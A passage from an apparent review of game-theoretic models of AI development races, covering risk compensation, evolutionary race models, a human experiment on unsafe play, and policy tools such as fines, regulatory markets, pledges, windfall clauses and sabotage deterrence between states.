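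*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* explores a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) in which each level of safety has a maximum performance that a developer can achieve. A safety discovery raises the safety available at every level of performance, and a developer can use the improvement to lower risk, raise performance or do some of both. Using it to raise performance is risk compensation, in which a developer takes more risk because the action itself has become safer. Risk compensation also appears in the model of deployment by Stafford and colleagues. They distinguish it from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm.

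This can happen without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory that chooses its level of capability *C* after outsiders have done an amount *S* of safety work. The laboratory's payoff is 0 in a catastrophe and *C* + *k* otherwise, where *k* measures how much better a world without AI is than a catastrophe. A survival probability of exp(−*C*/*S*) fits the essay's assumptions.

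A small increase in *C* raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The laboratory stops where the two are equal, so it chooses

*C* = *S* − *k*,

or no capability at all if *S* is below *k*. The table shows the result for *k* = 1, first without any limit on capability and then with a maximum of 3.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Chance of survival, capability at most 3 |
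|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 93% |

At first, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because the laboratory then builds systems that it would otherwise have left alone. The essay compares this with aviation, where if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because people could gain only so much by flying more recklessly. In the table, more safety work likewise raises the chance of survival once the laboratory reaches the maximum capability.

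Without a limit on capability, the laboratory's own expected payoff rises at every step, from 1 when *S* is 1 to about 1.9 when *S* is 4, even though its chance of survival falls by more than half. Developers may therefore be eager to join a safety programme because it lets them move faster. In that case, high participation would be a poor measure of how much the programme reduces the danger.

The sources differ on how often safety work increases total risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, it does so whenever *k* is positive and capability is far from its limit. Modeling Cooperation treats such an increase as an edge case of the competitive model. The increase requires a discovery that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins, and they think this is very unlikely in practice. A partial offset of the safety benefit requires much weaker assumptions than a complete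 reversal, so it is the safer prediction.

According to both sources, safety work helps most when developers are already building the most capable systems they can, because they cannot respond to it by going faster. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that this describes AI development, since developers do not seem to be holding back much out of concern for safety. If they never hold back, nothing offsets the benefit of safety work. However, an agreement that persuaded developers to hold back would also make it possible for them to respond to later safety gains by speeding up.

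### Less safety work, and cheaper computing

Developers can also respond to shared safety work by doing less of their own, which economists call crowding out. This matters when several companies contribute to one product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. Both affect the final product's safety and performance. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the product less safe. This could happen, for example, if the first company leaves safety work to the specialist, knowing that the law will require it. Stronger rules in the right place can improve both safety and performance and leave both companies better off.

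A shared programme might provide computing power as well as research. Jensen and colleagues study what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Each developer divides its computing power between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). Performance *p* is proportional to *X*ₚ^β. The odds that the developer causes no disaster are proportional to *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ), where θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

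If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its performance rises by a factor of 2^β and its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so the odds fall if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically and found that cheaper computing makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is above α/β and safer if it is below.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose each of two developers starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81%. If θ is 1.5 and both double all their spending, performance rises by 41% and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 78%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises that chance to about 84%. Little is known about which case is realistic. Jensen and colleagues cite many studies of how performance grows with computing power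 but acknowledge far less research on how safety changes with it.

Extra resources can make a race either safer or more dangerous, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, so pooling them does not necessarily reduce risk.

Concentrating the resources might work better than sharing them equally. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, provided that a disaster would harm that developer. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely, because it encourages the developer to compete harder without putting it out of its rivals' reach. Subsidizing the more cautious developer typically helps if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but often backfires if the difference is small. A voluntary club would also find such a subsidy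 hard to agree on, because the other developers would have to accept almost certain defeat.

A joint programme can avoid much of this problem if its members agree on how much risk to take as well as what research to share. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace use every safety gain to go faster, but this does no harm because they never pass the safety threshold.

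## Many developers who copy what succeeds, and an experiment with people

In most of the models so far, each developer works out its best reply to what its rivals will do. Companies may instead simply copy competitors that seem to be doing well, as the researchers do in LaCroix and Mohseni's model of ethics guidelines. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread. Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) traces the field to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on contests between animals. In biology, a successful strategy spreads because organisms that use it leave more offspring, while in an AI race it spreads because other developers imitate it.

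In the best-known model of this kind, by Han and colleagues, developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. The model shows which behaviour a population of developers would move towards, and whether that behaviour also gives them the highest payoff.

### How a strategy spreads

The population consists of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

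1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other earns. The number β measures how strongly success guides copying. If β is 0, the developer tosses a coin. If β is 0.1, it copies a rival that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%.

Very occasionally, a developer tries a different strategy at random. The new strategy then either dies out or takes over the population. In a large population, the evolutionary edge described earlier belongs to the *risk-dominant* strategy, the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to use either strategy. In an assurance game, restraint therefore has the edge if it is worthwhile for a developer that is only 50% confident that its rival will show restraint.

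### Payoffs in a round and in a race

In each round, two developers share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s*. The usual values are *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, which give the following payoffs if nobody inspects the developers.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
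|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Unsafe work dominates within a round, and two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so the rounds alone are not a prisoner's dilemma. The only reason to work safely is the risk of a setback. A developer that is always unsafe has probability *p*ᵣ of losing everything it earned in the race, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability.

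The first developer to complete *W* steps wins the prize *B*. Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and *conditionally safe*, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move.

### Three zones in a short race

In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the income from each round that the income hardly matters. Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds and share the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe developers finish after only *W*/*s* rounds, so each earns (1 − *p*ᵣ)*sB*/(2*W*) per round on average. Safety is better for the developers as a group if the first amount is larger, which means

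*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*ᵣ)*sB*/*W* per round, while the safe rival gets almost nothing. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety therefore earns more if

1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*s* + *s*/2),

which simplifies to

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the *innovation zone*, unsafe development gives developers the higher collective payoff and also spreads. Above 0.78, in the *compliance zone*, safe development gives the higher collective payoff and spreads. Between the cutoffs, in the *dilemma zone*, safe development would give the higher collective payoff, but unsafe development spreads.

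Suppose *p*ᵣ is 0.6, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. Two safe developers each earn about 51 per round. If one of them becomes unsafe, its payoff rises to about 61 and its rival's falls to 0.6. Others copy the unsafe developer, and once everyone is unsafe, each earns about 31.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts safe against a rival that is always unsafe falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so retaliating later doesn't stop the rival from winning.

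The dilemma zone contains two games. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if *B*/(2*W*) is at least (1 − *p*ᵣ)*sB*/*W*, which with *s* = 1.5 requires a risk of at least 0.67. The developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma between 0.33 and 0.67. From 0.67 to 0.78 they face an assurance game, but a developer does better by being safe only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be safe too, so unsafe development is still favoured. Even above 0.78, mutual unsafe development remains an equilibrium, because a lone safe developer would not win the prize.

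The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. A prize that arrives after 67 rounds instead of 100 then counts for 50% more, which makes sense if a developer that finishes early can start another race. If developers cared only about their total payoff from one race, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones and would also risk losing it. The lower cutoff would fall to zero and the upper one to 0.67, and the model would no longer suggest that a 30% risk can be worth taking.

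### Long races

A prize of 10,000 adds 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million, so in a very long race the income from each round decides the outcome. Without inspections, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − *p*ᵣ), so the safe pair earns more when the risk, *p*ᵣ, is above 0.5.

Retaliation is effective because a conditionally safe developer loses only one round to an unsafe rival before it responds. As the earlier comparison of private and shared risk showed, this strategy is favored over constant unsafe development when the risk is above 0.25. A developer that is always safe keeps paying for precautions while its rival takes the larger share of the market, so unconditional safety is favored only when the risk is above about 0.64.

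Between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is reversed, because conditional safety spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement here, but they measure welfare only by the developers' earnings.

Inspections also matter more in long races. In the model, an unsafe developer that inspectors catch loses its income for that round but can still win the prize. In a short race, this penalty is too small to affect behaviour. In a very long race, a 50% chance of detection in each round is enough to give unconditional safety the edge at any setback risk. (Later versions of the model add sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments.)

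A regulator using these results would need to know how long the race will last, how risky unsafe work is and how much it speeds developers up. Han acknowledges that the data to estimate the risks and gains usually don't exist early in a technology's development, when regulation might have the most effect.

### More than two teams

With *N* teams in a short race, safe teams win a share of the prize only if every team is safe. Safety then has the edge if

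*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*),

where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For two teams, *NH*ₙ is 3, which gives the earlier formula. The table shows the cutoffs for *s* = 1.5, along with the risk at which universal safety becomes an equilibrium, calculated from the same payoffs.

| Teams | Universal safety is an equilibrium from | Safety has the edge above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
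| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams. The risk above which safety is best for the group stays at 0.33, but each team has more to gain from being the only unsafe one. A lone unsafe team takes the whole prize, while its share under universal safety shrinks as more teams join. Extra competitors have the opposite effect in Polborn's first model.

In long races, the effect of extra teams comes partly from assuming a market of fixed size. If *b* is 6 and nobody inspects, the group earns most by being safe when the risk is above 0.33 with two teams, but only when it is above 0.83 with five. Five safe teams each receive 1.2 from the market and pay 1 for precautions, so each has only 0.2 left to protect. The effect would be weaker if more competitors also brought more customers.

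### A setback that harms only the careless

All these cutoffs are for private risk. They apply fairly well to a company that might lose its product and reputation after an accident, but they are of little use for a disaster that would also harm careful developers.

Han and colleagues' results for short races barely change when they let a disaster hurt safe developers too, because developers in the model have nothing to lose outside the race.

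Suppose that in the short race, a disaster happens with probability *p*ᵣ if at least one of two developers is always unsafe. It destroys the unsafe developers' earnings, as before, but now also costs each developer an amount equal to the prize. With *s* = 1.5, the group then earns most from safety when the risk is above 0.11 instead of 0.33, and copying what succeeds favours safety above 0.47 instead of 0.78.

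At a risk of 20%, unsafe development is best for the group if the setback is private, but it creates a dilemma if the disaster is shared in this way. At 60%, a private setback creates a dilemma, while a shared disaster makes safety spread. A larger loss outside the race would lower both cutoffs further. The model's case against regulating fairly risky development therefore does not apply to disasters that would harm everyone.

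### Uneven networks of competitors

In the original model, any developer can race any other, but real companies have particular competitors, and some compete in many more markets than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a network. Each developer races its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and sometimes copies a neighbour. The model includes only the two unconditional strategies.

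A regular grid, in which every developer has four neighbours, hardly changes the results. But in short races on *scale-free* networks, where most developers have only a few connections and a few *hubs* have a great many, safety spreads in much of the dilemma zone, particularly if a developer's competitors also tend to compete with each other. Unsafe development still prevails at the lower risks in that zone.

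A likely reason is that unsafe hubs eventually suffer when their neighbours copy them. With the payoffs in the earlier example, an unsafe hub earns about 61 per race against a safe neighbour. This success leads its neighbours to copy it, and its earnings fall to about 31 per race. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 51 per race. With 50 neighbours, it earns about 2,550 in total, far more than a developer with few connections can, so its neighbours are unlikely to switch to copying such a developer.

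Cimpeanu and colleagues also test what happens if some developers always work safely, whatever the payoff. In short races on scale-free networks, making the most connected developers permanently safe sharply reduces unsafe work among the rest. Without a network, making 10% of the population permanently safe has very little effect. In long races, a single permanently safe developer at the largest hub usually leads all 1,000 developers to work safely, even if they would earn more by taking risks.

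These benefits depend on hubs earning more because they run more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results look much like those for a regular grid. The model also gives every pair of neighbours its own race and prize. This may suit companies that sell AI products in many separate markets, but it poorly describes a handful of laboratories competing for one decisive lead, because there is only one prize to win and no large population to copy a hub.

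*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, criticises existing race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and neglecting users, institutions and social pressure. For instance, if customers avoided unsafe products, a company that cut corners might lose more income than it gained from speed.

### An experiment with 172 pairs

People may not play such a race as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 172 pairs of paid online participants. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, with the round payoffs in the table above. A safe choice moved the company one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half steps.

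The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

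Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected participants to choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a participant's choice in a separate gambling task to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

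The researchers added the 10% condition later, after noticing that behaviour differed from their original model. Participants in that condition chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from the other conditions was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics. The three conditions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. About 69% of participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The result is modest evidence that people respond to a large difference in risk.

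The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after an opponent's safe move would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

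Part of this pattern may arise because some pairs were more inclined to unsafe play throughout. The preregistered type of regression allows for such differences. In that regression, players who had just been safe had only about 1.3 times the odds of playing unsafe after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, compared with 1.9 times in the equivalent main regression. The lower estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

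The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just been safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant, and only in the regression that also included each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose unsafe development again. Participants who began with an unsafe move tended to make more unsafe moves later. These associations don't establish causes, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

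### Comparing participants with the equilibria

If players could choose only between constant safety and constant unsafe development, the experiment's rules would give these expected payoffs in points.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Lone unsafe player | Its safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

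In this restricted game, unsafe development is dominant if the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and safe development is dominant if it is above 92.1%. Between those cutoffs, both players being safe and both being unsafe are each equilibria. At a maximum risk of 10%, both players earn slightly more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so they do not face a dilemma.

The 60% and 90% conditions are therefore both assurance games, but they require very different amounts of trust. At 60%, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will. At 90%, about 3% confidence is enough. Yet participants were equally likely to choose unsafe development in both conditions, which is hard to explain if they were weighing these two strategies against each other.

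Participants could also switch between safe and unsafe moves during the race, which makes constant safety much less attractive. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can make one unsafe move at the start, then stay safe and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player would face only a 10% chance of a setback and expect about 99 points instead of 59. Constant safety is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three conditions.

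Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies, adding one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With maximum risks of 10% and 60%, players start unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium among these strategies. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe. At that risk, a conditionally safe player does well even against a rival who is always unsafe, because it stays half a step behind and never faces a setback. In a nine-round race, it keeps about 17 points, whereas a player who matched the rival from the start would expect about 7. Losing deliberately helps only because the loser doesn't face the risk, whereas a shared disaster would also harm the loser.

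The equilibrium at 90% also depends on the short list of strategies. Suppose a player facing a conditionally safe rival plays safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth on. The rival responds one round later and stays half a step behind, so the player who switched first always wins. That player's expected payoff is about 64 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, then, a player can gain by abandoning restraint just before the race might end.

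In the evolutionary model of the experiment, constant unsafe play dominates at 10%, the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies dominates at 60%, and conditional safety dominates at 90%. If success strongly influences whom players copy, unsafe play almost disappears at 90%, whereas participants chose it 56% of the time. The best-fitting version reproduces the broad pattern across conditions, but only because payoffs influence behaviour weakly. With β = 0.01, a player would copy someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, and players also switch strategies at random 5% of the time.

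### From participants to laboratories

The experiment is evidence about how people behave when they know the rules and can see a rival's progress. Its main finding fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people also respond to what the other player just did. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that increasing what a competitor itself loses in an accident would be enough to make it careful, at least once that loss is already large.

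The experiment is much weaker evidence about companies or states. The participants were individuals with an average age of about 28, who played anonymously for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes. A laboratory has advisers, time to reflect and ways to communicate with its rivals, but it does not know the probability of disaster. The experiment cannot show whether a laboratory's leaders would be more careful because the stakes are much higher, or less careful because they have already invested billions.

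Every participant also had a rival, and the rewards for winning never changed, so we can't tell from the results how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Some participants might have chosen the faster option even without a rival, since it paid more in every round. A condition in which participants worked alone would help to separate these explanations, and one with shared risk would make the game more like the disasters in most race models.

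The human experiment had only two players per race, so it does not test the prediction that more teams make safety harder to sustain. *Humans Are More Diverse* extends the game to groups of three to five, but with language models as the players. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the patterns differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices. Their behaviour is therefore a poor test of a theory about how developers respond to those payoffs.

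## Penalties, shared prizes, commitments and threats

Governments, industry bodies and rival states can change the game that developers play by making racing less profitable, making losing less damaging, or making one developer's restraint depend on another's. Each measure works only if someone has the right information and the power to act on it.

### Fines

Suppose an auditor catches a racing developer with probability *q* and fines it *F*. The expected fine is *qF*, which deters racing if it exceeds the gain from racing.

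In the prisoner's dilemma from the table of four games, where a safe win is worth 1, a developer gains 0.05 by racing against a restrained rival and 0.125 by racing against a racing one. Mutual restraint therefore becomes an equilibrium when the expected fine *qF* reaches 0.05, and restraint becomes dominant when *qF* exceeds 0.125. If the auditor catches half of all racers, the thresholds are fines of 0.10 and 0.25. A fine between them produces an assurance game, in which two developers who expect each other to race will still race, and pay the fine if caught.

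If the auditor catches only 10% of racers, the fines must be 0.5 and 1.25. The larger fine exceeds the value of a safe win, so a developer might be unable to pay it. Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because if the auditor wrongly fines a restrained developer with probability *f*, racing adds only (*q* − *f*)*F* to the expected fine. With *q* at 50% and *f* at 30%, the fines must be 0.25 and 0.625.

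### Who audits the auditor?

Auditors may have little incentive to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private regulators and every AI company must hire one. In the model, a thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, but after costs its payoff is 1 lower than that of a lax regulator, which catches nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they choose how safe to be.

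The government cannot tell the two kinds of regulator apart directly, so it has to pay for results. It could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every regulator and take the money back if it discovers an unsafe company that the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a *vigilant* incentive. The table shows a regulator's profit per company when the payment is 1.2.

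| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator that deters unsafe work catches no one and loses money. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies go back to unsafe work. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator profits from being thorough if companies respond to its thoroughness and the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1. It does not profit if companies would be unsafe, or safe, regardless of what it does. In simulations, many regulators become thorough where this would deter unsafe work, but some become lax again once companies are reliably safe.

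The vigilant incentive assumes that the government eventually discovers what the regulator missed. If it discovers only a fraction *v* of the failures, a lax regulator keeps the payment the rest of the time, and a regulator gains from being thorough only if *v* times the payment exceeds 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government must discover more than 83% of the failures. The rule for fining developers therefore also applies to paying regulators, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor companies.

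In one extension of the evolutionary model of a short race, regulators slow any unsafe company they catch to half the speed of a safe one. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the prize is large, safety has the evolutionary edge without regulation only if the risk from unsafe work is above 78%. A detection rate of 60% lowers that threshold to about 41%, close to the 33% above which safety is collectively better for the developers. At a detection rate of 90%, safety would have the edge even if unsafe work carried no risk.

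Bova and colleagues count this last result as over-regulation. They find that private regulators avoid it better than a government inspector does, because private regulators stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. That conclusion depends on whose losses they count. In an example about language models, they assume a risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed, and conclude that regulation would mostly be excessive. Over-regulation matters much less if an AI disaster also does enough harm to people outside the companies, for example harm equal to a fifth of what society gains from having AI sooner.

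### Slowing unsafe rivals and helping safe ones

Taking away income has little effect in a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead lets safe developers change a rival's speed, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The sanction starts in the round after the unsafe act and slows both the rival and the developer that imposes it.

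Suppose again that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and that the race takes 100 safe rounds. If a sanction lowers both developers' speeds by 0.75, safety combined with punishment is favored when the risk is above about 67%, compared with 78% without sanctions. If both lose 1, the cutoff is about 60%. If both lose 1.5 or more, neither can finish, and the cutoff falls to 33%, which eliminates the dilemma zone. Sanctions can therefore help even when they hurt the punisher as much as the offender, whereas in most models of social dilemmas, punishment works only if it does the punisher little harm.

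In the two milder cases, however, the unsafe developer still wins the whole prize, but later. The delay reduces its payoff because the model averages the prize over the length of the race. A developer that didn't care when it won would ignore such a sanction.

Sanctions suppress harmless speed when they slow the punisher only a little and the target a lot. If punishing an unsafe rival cuts a safe developer's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, the safe developer wins, and its strategy has the advantage even if unsafe work is completely harmless.

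A safe developer can also reward a safe rival by helping it move faster. If the help raises the rival's speed by *h* and lowers the helper's by *k*, helpers have the edge over unsafe developers when the risk exceeds

1 − (1 + *h* − *k*)/(3*s*),

where *s* is the relative speed of unsafe work. With *s* = 1.5, *h* = 3 and *k* = 1.5, the cutoff is about 44%. Helpers remain rare, because a safe developer that accepts help without giving any does better. But they can displace unsafe developers, and other safe developers then displace them.

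Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, because rewards do not suppress unsafe work where the risk is low. They prefer sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This advice depends on the assumption that safe development carries no risk at any speed. If more capable systems are dangerous even when developers take precautions, helping a careful developer go faster adds a risk that the model omits.

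### Pledges with a penalty for breach

Letting developers choose whether to accept the penalty might make it easier to stop unsafe work without also stopping fast work that is harmless. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers who can pledge to be safe before they race. The pledge binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down as a penalty, but one that openly refuses to pledge is not penalised.

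The most important strategy in the model is to pledge, work safely with anyone else who pledges, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses. A refuser then gains no head start, and the two developers end up either both safe or both unsafe. Ignoring the small cost of making a pledge, pledging is therefore better whenever the two are better off both working safely. When *s* is 1.5, this is true at any risk above 33%. Nobody has to estimate the risk for the developers in advance, because each learns from its own experience what works best.

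Commitments are vulnerable to developers that pledge and then race. If a sanction sets the punisher back by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, the cheat falls behind and loses. If it sets both back by 1 and the risk is below about 60%, cheats have the edge over honest pledgers who punish. Han and colleagues find similar results when an outside institution imposes the sanction instead.

Pledges do not protect people outside the agreement. Two developers may both refuse to make one because they find the risk acceptable, even if the public does not. Bova, Di Stefano and Han therefore say that pledges cannot replace government targets when a disaster would harm others. In a winner-takes-all race, a pledge would also have to depend on every developer joining, because if two rivals kept it while a third raced, the third would take the prize.

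### Giving away part of the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise that whoever wins the race will donate a share τ of any extremely large profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. In Bova and colleagues' model of the clause, *w* measures how bad a developer considers a donation. At *w* = 0, a donated prize is as good as one the developer keeps, and at *w* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

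The clause leaves the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model unchanged except that enmity, *e*, falls to

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

In the earlier case with public capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If *w* is also 0.4 and the developers pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. If they instead pledge about 71%, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses total safety.

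The leader gains from this even though it gives most of the prize away. Without the clause, its expected payoff is 0.4, because its system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With the 71% pledge, it is certain of an outcome worth about 0.71. The second developer's payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.57.

When developers know everyone's capabilities, a clause that benefits all of them exists if the leader is not already completely safe and

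*w* ≤ 1/(1 + *s*),

where *s* is now the leader's safety level without the clause. In the example, the limit is about 0.71. A leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe already has only something to lose by signing.

Developers who sign before they know their capabilities would have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee total safety, and each would then get 1 − *w*. With two developers, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, they prefer this to an ordinary race if *w* is below about 0.42. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the limit rises to about 0.83, because the ordinary race then has a two-thirds chance of disaster.

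A developer that stayed outside the clause would still benefit from the others' caution. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest an agreement that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a developer gives up nothing by signing unless everyone else does. Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, and any one developer can block the agreement.

Bova and colleagues also argue that the clause is credible, because developers who learn their capabilities during the race would usually still prefer to have it. But this does not show that the winner will pay. Once the race is over and the system has proved safe, the winner gains nothing by paying, and they acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If everyone expected only a 50% chance of payment, the 71% pledge would work like a pledge of about 36%, and the leader's safety would be 0.53 instead of 1.

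### A fee on cooperation

Kapelko argues from Tan's preemption model that cooperation between developers may itself increase the danger. In that model, a developer deploys once its system is valuable enough. If two laboratories share computing power, data or research, their systems reach that value sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko proposes a "matchmaker" that would arrange such deals, charge a *Pigouvian* fee, equal to the harm each deal causes, and spend the money on safety research.

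For two equally placed laboratories, the fee is

*aD* × 2(*k* − 1)/*g*,

where *a* is the yearly rise in the chance that a system is safe, *D* is the loss from a disaster, *k* is the factor by which the deal raises the value of their systems, and *g* is the yearly growth of that value. Suppose each system is worth 10, *D* is 10, the deal adds 10% to their value, and the value grows by 50% a year. The deal then brings deployment forward by about 0.2 years. If the chance of safety rises by five percentage points a year, that costs one point, and the fee is 0.2. The deal gives the laboratories a total gain of 2, so they would still want it.

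A fee that covered only the laboratories' losses would be far too low if a disaster also harmed everyone else. If the rest of the world stood to lose 1,000, raising the risk of disaster by one percentage point would cause an expected harm of 10, so a deal that did this and was worth 2 to the laboratories should not go ahead.

The fee discourages deals that do more harm than good, but it does not make the remaining ones safe. Their safety depends on how much of the funded research also speeds up capabilities. Kapelko proves that if this share is small enough, the range of values in which developers race at an expected loss eventually disappears. If the share is too large, arranging more deals cannot help, because the danger grows faster than the matchmaker can reduce it.

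Participation is voluntary, so the fee must be smaller than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one without help. Laboratories that have met through the matchmaker could later deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding them from future deals, which deters them if they are patient and expect many more deals. He leaves open how to stop national programmes from bypassing the matchmaker, and notes that there is no standard way to estimate *D* or the rate at which safety improves.

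### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

States have no authority above them to collect fines or fees, but they can threaten each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival would have reason to act whether it feared that the project would succeed or that its builders would lose control of it.

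The threat of sabotage depends on three conditions. Rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project in time, through spying or agreed inspections, and tell it apart from ordinary commercial services. Each side must know that the other is ready to act. Sabotage must also not escalate into war. To prevent that, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on a ladder of responses, rising from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

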